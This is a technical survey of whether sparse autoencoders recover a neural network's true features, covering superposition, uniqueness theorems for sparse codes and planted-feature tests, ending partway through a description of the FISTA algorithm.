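# Whether sparse decomposition recovers a neural network's true features

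## What it would mean to recover a network's true features

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called an *activation*. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, tries to break activations into parts that people can understand and check. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that these directions are the network's *features*, the properties of the input that the network represents. This is disputed, partly because "the network's features" can mean several things.

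### Features as directions

Individual neurons are the obvious candidates for the parts. Some neurons respond to one recognisable property, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Most work in the field therefore assumes that a feature is a direction in activation space, which may run across many neurons. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation is the weighted sum

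$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n .$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to believe that networks represent features as directions. In models that represent words as vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each have a direction. A neuron in the next layer can also pick out a feature stored as a direction with one weighted sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two known exceptions, quantities that vary along curved surfaces in language models and concepts that span several dimensions.

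A space of $m$ dimensions can contain at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If a layer stores more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up traces of others, called *interference*. Storing features this way is called *superposition*. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions do not overlap.

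### Why sparsity makes overlap affordable

Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues show this with the smallest case, two features that share one number. Each is present (value 1) with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the layer stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel and it outputs zero for both. Its expected squared error, summed over both features, is $2p^2$. Storing the first feature perfectly and always outputting zero for the second gives an expected error of $p$. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is fifty times smaller. The decoder has to be non-linear, because the best linear one explains only half of each feature's variance, no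 matter how rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

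An arrangement of three features in a plane will be useful throughout this section:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) store red, green and blue along three directions of length 1 that lie at 120 degrees to one another. If only one colour is present, taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and setting negative results to zero recovers it. The colour that is present gives its own strength $t$, and the other two give $-t/2$, which becomes zero.

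The number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension, so a layer a few hundred or a few thousand numbers wide could in principle hold a very large number of features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse coding explains data using a few entries from a large dictionary. Olshausen and Field introduced it in 1996 to learn a dictionary for patches of natural images. By 2007, according to *Representation Learning* (2012), machine-learning researchers were adding sparsity penalties to autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Others applied sparse coding to word vectors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Faruqui and colleagues (2015) in which people had to spot the odd word out in a list. They were right 57 per cent of the time with lists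 drawn from the raw vectors and 71 per cent with lists drawn from the sparse ones. The toy models of 2022 then gave researchers a reason to expect sparse structure inside networks generally. In 2023, two groups trained SAEs on the activations of language models, Bricken's and that of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, who reported their work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

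An SAE has two halves. The *encoder* takes an activation $x$, computes one weighted sum per latent (a latent is one unit of the SAE) and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as ReLU. The output is the *code* $c$, a list that is mostly zeros. The *decoder* multiplies each latent's coefficient by that latent's direction and adds the results up. In the version of Bricken and colleagues,

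$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, c + b_d .$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make a loss small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, weighted by $\lambda$. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients, without making the code sparser. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations.

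Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over more thorough sparse coding algorithms for two reasons. First, SAEs can handle very large datasets. Second, a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE resembles a layer of the network and should be about as powerful.

Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, low, but finding the code with the lowest L0 is computationally intractable in general, so they penalize L1 instead. This penalty makes every active coefficient too small. Suppose one feature is present with strength $a$ and its latent has exactly the right direction. The loss for a coefficient $c$ is then $(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest at $c = a - \lambda/2$. A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ gets a coefficient of zero.

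TopK, the variant in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. This removes the shrinkage and lets the experimenter choose L0 directly, but it gives simple and complicated inputs the same number of latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the $Bk$ largest coefficients across a batch of $B$ activations, so some activations get more than $k$ and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, because the code for one input should not depend on the other inputs in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

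The main argument for both variants is that they give better reconstruction at a given sparsity. This is useful in a tool, but it provides little evidence about whether the directions are the network's true features.

### Scoring a reconstruction and scoring a match

Two kinds of score are common in this literature. *Explained variance* compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

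$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and anyone with the activations can compute the score. *Cosine matching* also requires the true directions. The cosine similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true direction, an experimenter finds the most similar learned direction and counts the feature as recovered if the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. This follows Cunningham and colleagues' goal that every feature of the network should have some dictionary direction close to it. The criterion allows any number of extra latents that match no true feature.

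An SAE can have a perfect score for reconstruction and a low score for recovering the true features. Suppose the true features are the three directions at 120 degrees, and an SAE has instead learned the four directions right, left, up and down. Non-negative sums of at most two of these reproduce every point in the plane, so explained variance is 1 and the code is sparse. "Right" coincides with $w_1$. The nearest matches for $w_2$ and $w_3$ are "up" and "down", each with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The SAE has therefore recovered only one of the three features if the threshold for a match is 0.9, but all three if it is 0.8. High similarities are easier to get by chance in a plane than in a space with many dimensions. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of around 0.04, so 0.87 would be strong evidence of a real relation.

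### Three senses of "true"

Cosine matching presupposes a list of true directions, and there are at least three candidates for what belongs on it.

In one sense, a true feature is a *factor that generated the data*. Klindt and colleagues use this sense. They suppose that hidden variables, such as whether a scene contains an elephant, produce the image, which the network then maps to an activation. They argue that for networks trained to classify, the whole mapping from variables to activation is linear, provided that it is invertible and that every variable matters for the task. If it is linear, sparse coding has a chance of recovering the variables. They concede that the picture of data as the output of such variables is "somewhat controversial". A network also need not store every factor. In one regime of the toy setting in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a layer represents more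 features than it has dimensions and still leaves others out. Analyzing the activations cannot find the omitted factors, even though they are present in the data.

A feature can also be true in the sense that the network computes with its direction, so that changing the activation along that direction changes what later layers do. Bricken and colleagues stress that this needs separate evidence, because an SAE is trained only on activations and its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that play no role in the network's function. They tested a latent that is active mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. When they subtracted the latent's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They take no position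 on whether models are composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

In the third sense, a true feature is a *unit of the shortest description*, an entry in the dictionary that lets us describe the activations in the fewest bits. This definition doesn't depend on how the data arose or what the network later does with the activations.

All three can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer holds two numbers as the network processes a text. The first becomes 1 when a bracket opens, and the second becomes 1 when it closes. The next layer uses only whether the bracket is still open, which it computes by subtracting the second number from the first.

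| State of the text | Share of positions | Activation | What the next layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bracket yet | 50% | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Bracket open | 10% | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Bracket closed | 40% | (1, 1) | 0 |

The generating factors are the writer's two acts, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network computes with (1, −1), so moving the activation along (1, 1) does not affect the next layer. The pair that gives the shortest description is (1, 0) for "open" and (1, 1) for "finished pair", because at most one unit is then active at a time. A coder that treats its units as independent uses 1.44 bits per position with this pair and 1.97 with the generating factors. Both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly. An SAE trained to be sparse would favour the "open" and "finished pair" dictionary, since it has the lower L0 and, with directions scaled to length 1, the lower L1 too.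 Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the goal is to recover the writer's acts or to summarise the activations economically.

Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and worked with one that does not fit neatly into any of these senses. They define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They call this definition slightly circular. It also makes the features of one network depend on how a larger one would behave.

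### Three ways to fail

Even after the sense of "true" is settled, a method can go wrong for different reasons, and the remedies differ.

Several sets of features may fit a network's activations equally well. If two features are always both present in freely varying amounts, the activations fill a region of a plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane reproduce them perfectly. More data of the same kind can't determine which pair is correct. That requires a further assumption, and theorems establish which assumptions are enough to leave a single answer.

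*The objective may score a wrong answer above the right one.* This happens in the bracket case if the goal is to recover the generating factors. Better training then brings the SAE closer to the wrong optimum. A known example in language models is absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on inputs where a more specific latent already includes its direction.

*Training may not find the best solution to the objective.* In the TopK method, for example, a latent that is never among the $k$ largest receives no training signal, so it cannot improve and is called "dead". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adds a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the others missed. Bricken and colleagues also found dead units when using the L1 penalty, and periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

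A common check is to train several SAEs from different random starts and compare their dictionaries. Differences suggest that several dictionaries are equally good or that training was faulty. Matching dictionaries can still be wrong, because a flawed objective can lead every run to the same incorrect result.

### Two active features at 120 degrees

The three directions in the plane show how an objective comes to prefer a wrong answer, even when the dictionary is already perfect and only the code is in doubt. Suppose features 2 and 3 are both present with strength 1. Because the three directions sum to zero, the activation is

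$$w_2 + w_3 = -w_1 = (-1, 0).$$

The true code is (0, 1, 1), but the code (−1, 0, 0) gives the same activation with one active feature instead of two and an L1 norm of 1 instead of 2. A method that looks for the sparsest code and allows negative coefficients will therefore choose (−1, 0, 0), which wrongly represents feature 1 as present in a negative amount and the other two features as absent. Explained variance does not reveal the error, because the reconstruction is perfect.

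Requiring coefficients to be zero or positive fixes this. Every code for the activation has the form $(t,\ 1+t,\ 1+t)$, because adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged. The wrong answer has $t = -1$, which the constraint rules out. Among the remaining codes, where $t \ge 0$, both L0 and L1 are smallest only at $t = 0$, the true code. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note more generally that, in this arrangement, if at most two colours are present, in non-negative amounts, the activation determines them uniquely.

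Unequal strengths cause the other problem, which is that several codes can fit equally well. Suppose feature 2 has strength 1 and feature 3 has strength 0.4. Three signed codes then fit using two features each: the true one, (0, 1, 0.4), and two others, (−0.4, 0.6, 0) and (−1, 0, −0.6). Minimizing L0 can't distinguish them because they use the same number of features. Minimizing L1 selects (−0.4, 0.6, 0), which is wrong. Requiring non-negative strengths again leaves only the true code.

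An SAE satisfies this constraint because ReLU never returns a negative coefficient. However, its encoder cannot return the right code in every case, even though that code exists and is unique. Suppose latent 2 should output 1 whenever feature 2 is present with strength 1, alone or together with one of the others. Adding $w_1$ or $w_3$ to the activation must then leave the latent's weighted sum unchanged, so its encoder weights must be perpendicular to both directions. In a plane, only zero weights meet this condition, and a latent with zero weights cannot respond to any feature. Longer training would not help, because the limitation comes from the encoder's form.

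The repair also depends on two facts about the network that the activations do not reveal. If the network uses negative amounts of feature 1, say to mark the opposite of red, then (−1, 0, 0) is the correct code, and the constraint forbids it. If all three features can be present together, the code is not unique even with non-negative amounts. In the colour example of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a dark red with code (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with code (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same activation, so a sparse method will report dark red for both.

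## When a sparse decomposition is provably unique

Suppose every activation is exactly a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed set. Mathematicians have worked out when the directions and their weights can be recovered from the activations alone. The problem is easier when the directions are already known and only the weights are missing, but an SAE has to find both.

As before, the layer has $m$ dimensions and there are $n$ directions of length 1. An activation is $h = Wc$, where the columns of $W$ are the directions and the code $c$ is *k-sparse*, meaning that at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero.

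### Spark

The *spark* of a dictionary $W$ is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set in which some weighted sum equals zero with weights that are not all zero. Every k-sparse code is unique if and only if the spark exceeds $2k$. If two different k-sparse codes $c$ and $c'$ give the same activation, then $W(c - c') = 0$. Since $c - c'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, some set of $2k$ or fewer directions is dependent. Conversely, if $2k$ or fewer directions are dependent, the equation setting their weighted sum to zero can be rearranged to have at most $k$ terms on each side, which gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

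The three directions at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, because any two are independent and all three sum to zero. Spark therefore guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single active feature. The codes (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 0), for example, produce the same vector, because the second and third directions add up to the negative of the first. Spark ignores the signs of coefficients, so banning negative ones could make some codes unique that the spark guarantee does not cover.

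One experiment with planted features has 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. Any 101 vectors in 100 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 101. Randomly drawn directions reach this maximum with probability 1, so codes with up to 50 active features are unique. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary passes the test for k-sparse codes if $m \ge 2k$.

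The limit of 50 guarantees uniqueness for every code, but most codes remain unique well beyond it. Two different sets of 99 such directions span different 99-dimensional subspaces, whose intersection has zero volume within each. So if the strengths vary continuously, then with probability 1 a code with 99 active features is the only code of that size that produces the same vector.

However, spark is not very useful in practice. Checking whether a dictionary passes the test is NP-hard, which means nobody has an efficient general method and few computer scientists expect one. Spark also detects only exact linear dependence, so two directions a hundredth of a degree apart count as independent, even though slight noise would make them impossible to tell apart.

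### Mutual coherence

*Mutual coherence*, written $\mu$, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two different directions. A computer can find it by comparing every pair, which takes about 5.1 million comparisons for 3,200 directions. Mutual coherence gives a lower bound on the spark.

To see how, suppose that the weights $z_i$ make the directions sum to zero. Take the dot product of that sum with $w_i$. The term for $w_i$ contributes $z_i$, and each other term contributes at most $\mu |z_j|$ in size, so

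$$|z_i| \le \mu \sum_{j \ne i} |z_j| , \qquad \text{or} \qquad |z_i| \le \frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\, \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Adding this up over the non-zero weights shows that there must be at least $1 + 1/\mu$ of them. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and k-sparse codes are unique whenever

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right).$$

When the same inequality holds, minimizing the L1 norm also finds the true code, and this minimization is computationally easy. Any $k$ of the weights $z_i$ then hold less than half of the L1 norm of $z$. Moving from the true code to another code that fits means adding some such $z$, which adds more to the L1 norm outside the active entries than it can remove within them. The true code therefore has the smallest L1 norm of all codes that fit.

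The price is a much lower limit on $k$. The $n \times n$ table of dot products between the directions has ones on its diagonal and rank at most $m$, which forces its squared entries to sum to at least $n^2/m$. It follows that

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} .$$

For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.098, so the guarantee covers at most 5 active features even with the best possible arrangement. If the directions are random, the closest of the 5.1 million pairs typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.49, and the guarantee covers only one active feature.

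### Between 1 and 50 active features

For random directions, codes with up to 50 active features are unique, but the coherence guarantee covers only one active feature. The guarantee is pessimistic because it depends only on the least orthogonal pair of directions in the dictionary. Finding a code with 50 active features by brute force would mean trying about $10^{110}$ sets of directions.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, fills much of the gap by asking what happens with a typical dictionary. According to Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, its methods recover k-sparse codes accurately if

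$$m \ge C k \log(n/k)$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on the other quantities. If $C$ were 2, a value chosen here only for illustration, 100 dimensions would be enough for 8 active features out of 3,200.

These results often rest on the *restricted isometry property*. A dictionary has it at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Wz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

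for every sufficiently sparse $z$. When $z$ is the difference between two codes, the left-hand inequality means that two codes with nearly the same activation must themselves be nearly the same, so a little noise does little harm. Random dictionaries of the right size have the property with high probability. Training does not draw a network's directions at random, though, and checking the property for a particular dictionary means examining an enormous number of combinations.

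### When the directions are unknown too

When $W$ is unknown, no method can recover the order of the directions or their scale, since doubling a direction and halving its coefficients leaves their product unchanged. Hillar and Sommer prove that the spark condition is again enough to determine everything else if the data are sufficiently varied.

The case of two active features shows why. Each activation lies in the plane spanned by its two feature directions. Any two activations lie in a common plane, so two are not enough to identify a pair of features, but three do so only by coincidence or because they share a pair. Given three activations from every pair, any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds each activation from two directions must reproduce every plane. It must then also contain direction 1, because the plane of directions 1 and 2 meets the plane of directions 1 and 3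 along that line.

In general, Hillar and Sommer's theorems require $k+1$ activations with random strengths from every possible set of $k$ directions. For 3,200 directions, that means 15 million activations if two features are active at a time, 22 billion for three and $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ for five. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations. Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with less data than their theorems require, at least under moderate compression. The requirement that every combination occur is harder to relax.

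Garfinkle and Hillar require only some of the combinations, chosen so that each direction appears equally often and is the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it. Data in which direction 1 never appeared without direction 2 would fail this condition. For 3,200 directions arranged in a ring, it is enough that neighbours occur together, which takes 3,200 pairs instead of 5.1 million. Each pair then needs far more examples, about 16 billion activations in total, though in simulations of small cases a small fraction of the theoretical number was nearly always enough. The theorem also allows noise, and the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to it.

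The data can determine the directions even when the spark condition fails. In one of their examples, $e_1$ to $e_5$ are perpendicular and the sixth direction is $v = e_1 + e_3 + e_5$. The six directions are arranged in a ring, and only neighbours occur together. Some two-feature codes are ambiguous because four of the directions are linearly dependent, which makes $v - e_5$ equal to $e_1 + e_3$. The data still determine all six directions, because $e_1$ and $e_3$ never occur together.

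A dictionary with too many entries is another matter. If each direction appears in $r$ of the observed combinations and the learned dictionary has $\bar n$ entries, Garfinkle and Hillar guarantee that at least

$$n - (r-1)(\bar n - n)$$

of the true directions are in it. With two or more features active at a time, $r$ is at least 2, so each surplus entry removes at least one direction from the guarantee. At twice the true size nothing remains of it. Researchers who train SAEs do not know the true size and often choose very wide dictionaries.

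All these theorems apply to dictionaries that reconstruct the data within the permitted sparsity and error. They do not show that any training procedure will find such a dictionary, a question Hillar and Sommer leave open.

### Theorems about SAEs

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study the training objective of a simplified SAE that has no offsets and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They assume that features are active independently of one another. They prove that the true feature directions minimize the reconstruction loss as the probability of each feature being active approaches zero, and that this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. Under such extreme sparsity, almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature. The matching latent returns that feature's strength, and the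 others return zero provided that no two feature directions form an acute angle.

That condition excludes most superposition. In $m$ dimensions, there can be at most $2m$ directions with no acute angle between any two of them. The theorem therefore covers at most 200 features in 100 dimensions and cannot apply to 3,200.

When features are less sparse, Cui and colleagues find that the true directions still minimize the loss in certain regular arrangements, but the codes are distorted. With three directions at 120 degrees and strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Part of the problem is the same ambiguity as between salmon and dark red in the colour example. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces the same activation with fewer active features, so no method that prefers sparse codes would return the true one. The encoder adds a separate error, because (0.3, 0, 0) does not reproduce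 the activation.

Agreement between SAEs is a more modest target. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when two SAEs trained separately on unlimited data must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes. Researchers can test for agreement without knowing the true features, but two SAEs can agree and both be wrong.

One of their theorems shows that two encoders with the same dictionary can still assign different codes to the same input. For example, a dictionary could consist of the two axes of a plane and two more directions between them. Any point in the plane is a weighted sum of the two axes, and also of the other two directions, so two encoders can activate different latents and reconstruct the point equally well. The general construction is extreme because it packs the whole dictionary into a space with only as many dimensions as there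 are active latents.

Their tests on artificial data show a more ordinary cause, the encoder. They generated activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time, and trained SAEs that allow negative coefficients. After matching, the directions in pairs of dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 49 per cent (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). When Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a standard sparse coding algorithm, the overlap rose to 91 per cent. An encoder that refines its code over five steps, trained with a penalty on poorly conditioned dictionaries, raised it to nearly 100 per cent. The same design lowered agreement on activations from a language model, so better encoders do not solve the problem in general.

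Their positive theorem requires the restricted isometry property only for combinations of latents that actually occur, taken two at a time. If the combinations and strengths are varied enough and the reconstruction error is small enough, the dictionaries and the codes must nearly agree. As in the earlier theorems, the proof matches the subspaces spanned by the combinations and then intersects them. After the paper was accepted, they began to formalize the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. The corrected version requires the strengths within each combination to be spread over a region with positive volume.

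### Why a network would store sparse sums at all

The results so far assume that activations are sparse sums. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) try to derive this from training. They consider a network that predicts labels from an input, with a linear readout from its last layer. Each input is generated from $n$ hidden variables $z$, at most $k$ of which are non-zero. The labels depend only on $r$ weighted sums of these variables, written $A^*z$.

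If the layer has at least $r$ dimensions, a perfectly trained network matches the label probabilities exactly. Zhou and Klindt assume that the log-odds between any two labels are linear in the variables, so the part of the activation that the readout uses must also be a linear function of them, $Az$. A change in the variables leaves $Az$ unchanged exactly when it leaves $A^*z$ unchanged, so $A$ has the same spark as $A^*$. If that spark exceeds $2k$, the activation determines the variables.

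This theorem concerns the code for a given $A$. An SAE also has to learn $A$, and Zhou and Klindt's own experiment shows that this makes recovery harder. They compressed 16 variables into 8 dimensions. When given the directions, a sparse solver recovered the variables almost perfectly whether one, two or three were active. Dictionary learning, which had to learn the directions itself, reached an average correlation of 0.86 with the true variables when one was active, and did notably worse with more.

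Their other theorem covers a layer with fewer than $r$ dimensions, which cannot match the label probabilities. The best network is then generally non-linear in the variables. In their experiments with $r = 8$, non-linear encoders beat linear ones at 2, 4 and 6 dimensions and matched them at 8 and 10. If activations depend non-linearly on the variables in this way, no dictionary of fixed directions can describe them exactly.

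The two theorems do not cover every case, however. The negative theorem assumes that the variables fill a solid region of $n$-dimensional space, whereas exactly sparse variables lie on slices with no volume. None of the three distributions in the experiments was exactly sparse. It remains open whether a layer that is too narrow would also distort exactly sparse variables.

### The assumptions, applied to language models

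| Assumption | Theorems that need it | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are sums of fixed directions, exactly or nearly | All the recovery theorems; Zhou and Klindt derive it | Doubtful. Some known quantities follow curved surfaces. |
| At most $k$ features are active | Hillar and Sommer; Garfinkle and Hillar; Nelson and colleagues (for latents); Zhou and Klindt | Doubtful. Nobody knows $k$, and it probably varies between inputs. |
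| Features are independent and almost never active together | Cui and colleagues | Very doubtful. One word can be French, plural and a noun. |
| No two directions form an acute angle | Cui and colleagues | Impossible for more than $2m$ features. |
| No small set of directions is dependent, or close to it | Hillar and Sommer; Zhou and Klindt; weaker forms in Garfinkle and Hillar and in Nelson and colleagues | Plausible for exact dependence. Related features may have very similar directions. |
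| Features occur in varied combinations | Hillar and Sommer; Garfinkle and Hillar; Nelson and colleagues | Doubtful. Text about Paris is nearly always text about a city. |
| Strengths vary freely within each combination | The same three | Doubtful for features that are simply on or off. |
| Activations are bounded | Nelson and colleagues | Harmless. Researchers can rescale them. |
| Coefficients give the best fit for the chosen latents | Nelson and colleagues | Not automatic, but researchers can refit them. |
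| Training reaches the best possible solution | Cui and colleagues, for the SAE; Zhou and Klindt, for the network | Doubtful in both cases. |
| The input determines the hidden variables | Zhou and Klindt | Doubtful. Much text is ambiguous. |
| Log-odds are linear in the variables, and the layer is wide enough | Zhou and Klindt, positive theorem | Unknown. It also concerns the last layer, while many SAEs are trained on earlier ones. |

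Nelson and colleagues' theorem also requires the reconstruction error to be small on every activation. The limit depends on how varied the strengths are and how well separated the combinations are. For activations of length 1, it is at most $1/(24\sqrt{k})$, or 0.007 with 40 active latents. Their best SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model, has a mean squared error of 0.148, so its error on some activations is at least 0.38, more than fifty times the limit. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about these SAEs, but it does not rule out uniqueness either, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. On the artificial data, the SAEs with the five-step encoder also exceeded the limit, with a typical error of about 0.03, but their dictionaries still matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.999.

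## Planted features: tests where the answer is known

The theorems don't establish whether a trained SAE finds the right directions. One way to test this is to choose the directions in advance, generate artificial activations from them, train an SAE on those activations and compare its dictionary with the planted directions.

### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The features occur independently of one another, about 20 at a time, with positive strengths mostly close to 1. The test has 32 features per dimension, in line with the width of many SAEs for language models, whereas earlier planted tests typically had about two.

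They trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, described earlier, and two other types, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets coefficients below it to zero. Matryoshka arranges its latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. All four had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, both matching the planted data.

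A feature counts as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Such a match would rarely occur by chance, because the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a similarity of only about 0.35.

In one version of the test, every feature is present in 1 in 160 activations. In the other, frequencies range from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This range imitates the long tail of rare features that researchers see in language models.

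| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

Explained variance does not reflect these differences. With equal feature frequencies, the three SAEs that recovered almost nothing still reached about 0.67. With long-tailed frequencies, all four reached about 0.71, although TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others.

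Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. But on language models, TopK SAEs scored little better than versions with randomly fixed parts, so the team regards TopK's advantage here as an artefact of the simple data and does not recommend TopK on that basis.

### How wrong directions reconstruct well

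With long-tailed frequencies, most features hardly affect the loss. The features are independent and similar in strength, so each one's share of the variance is roughly its share of all activity. In this test, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of activity, and the most common 12.5 per cent (400 features) for about 71 per cent. A dictionary with only those 400 features and perfect codes would therefore have an explained variance of about 0.71. The rarest 1,600 features together contribute less than 1 per cent, so an SAE can miss half of the planted directions with almost no increase in loss.

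This explanation is incomplete. The three weaker SAEs matched only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, too few to produce an explained variance of 0.71 on their own, so some of that variance must come from latents that match no planted feature closely.

The equal-frequency test shows how far such latents can get. Take 3,200 new random directions that have nothing to do with the planted ones, and an activation of length 1. The dot products between the activation and these directions have a typical size of 0.1, but the 20 largest average about 0.28. Adding up those 20 directions gives a vector whose component along the activation is $20 \times 0.28 = 5.6$. The rest of each direction points somewhere unrelated, so these parts largely cancel and leave a component of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.96 = 4.3$ at right angles to the activation. After rescaling, the sum explains

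$$\frac{5.6^2}{5.6^2 + 4.3^2} \approx 0.63$$

of the activation's squared length. The three failing SAEs reached 0.67 after training. In this setting, then, an explained variance of two thirds says almost nothing about whether the directions are right, because a random dictionary with a simple rule for choosing latents does nearly as well.

### The dictionary or the encoder?

As in Nelson and colleagues' tests, good directions do not guarantee good codes. A TopK SAE could recover 99.9 per cent of the directions and still get most of its codes wrong. Suppose that an SAE had all 3,200 true directions and also used them as its encoder weights. A feature with strength 1 would give a reading of about 1 and an absent feature about 0, but interference from the other features would shift each reading by around 0.5. With nearly 3,200 absent features, about 50 would give a reading above 1 by chance,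 so most of the 20 largest readings would belong to absent features. Other encoder weights would not help much because, as with the three directions at 120 degrees, no single weighted sum can avoid all the other features.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, try to separate the two kinds of error by replacing parts of a trained SAE. In place of the encoder they use FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It has no trained weights. For each activation $h$ and a given dictionary $W$, it looks for the code that minimizes

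$$\tfrac12 \lVert h - Wc \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

FISTA starts with a code of zeros and repeats two steps. It first computes the reconstruction error $h - Wc$ and changes each coefficient in proportion to the dot product between its direction and that error. It then moves every coefficient a fixed amount towards zero, and any that would cross zero stop there. Each round starts from a point extrapolated from the previous two codes, which speeds up convergence.

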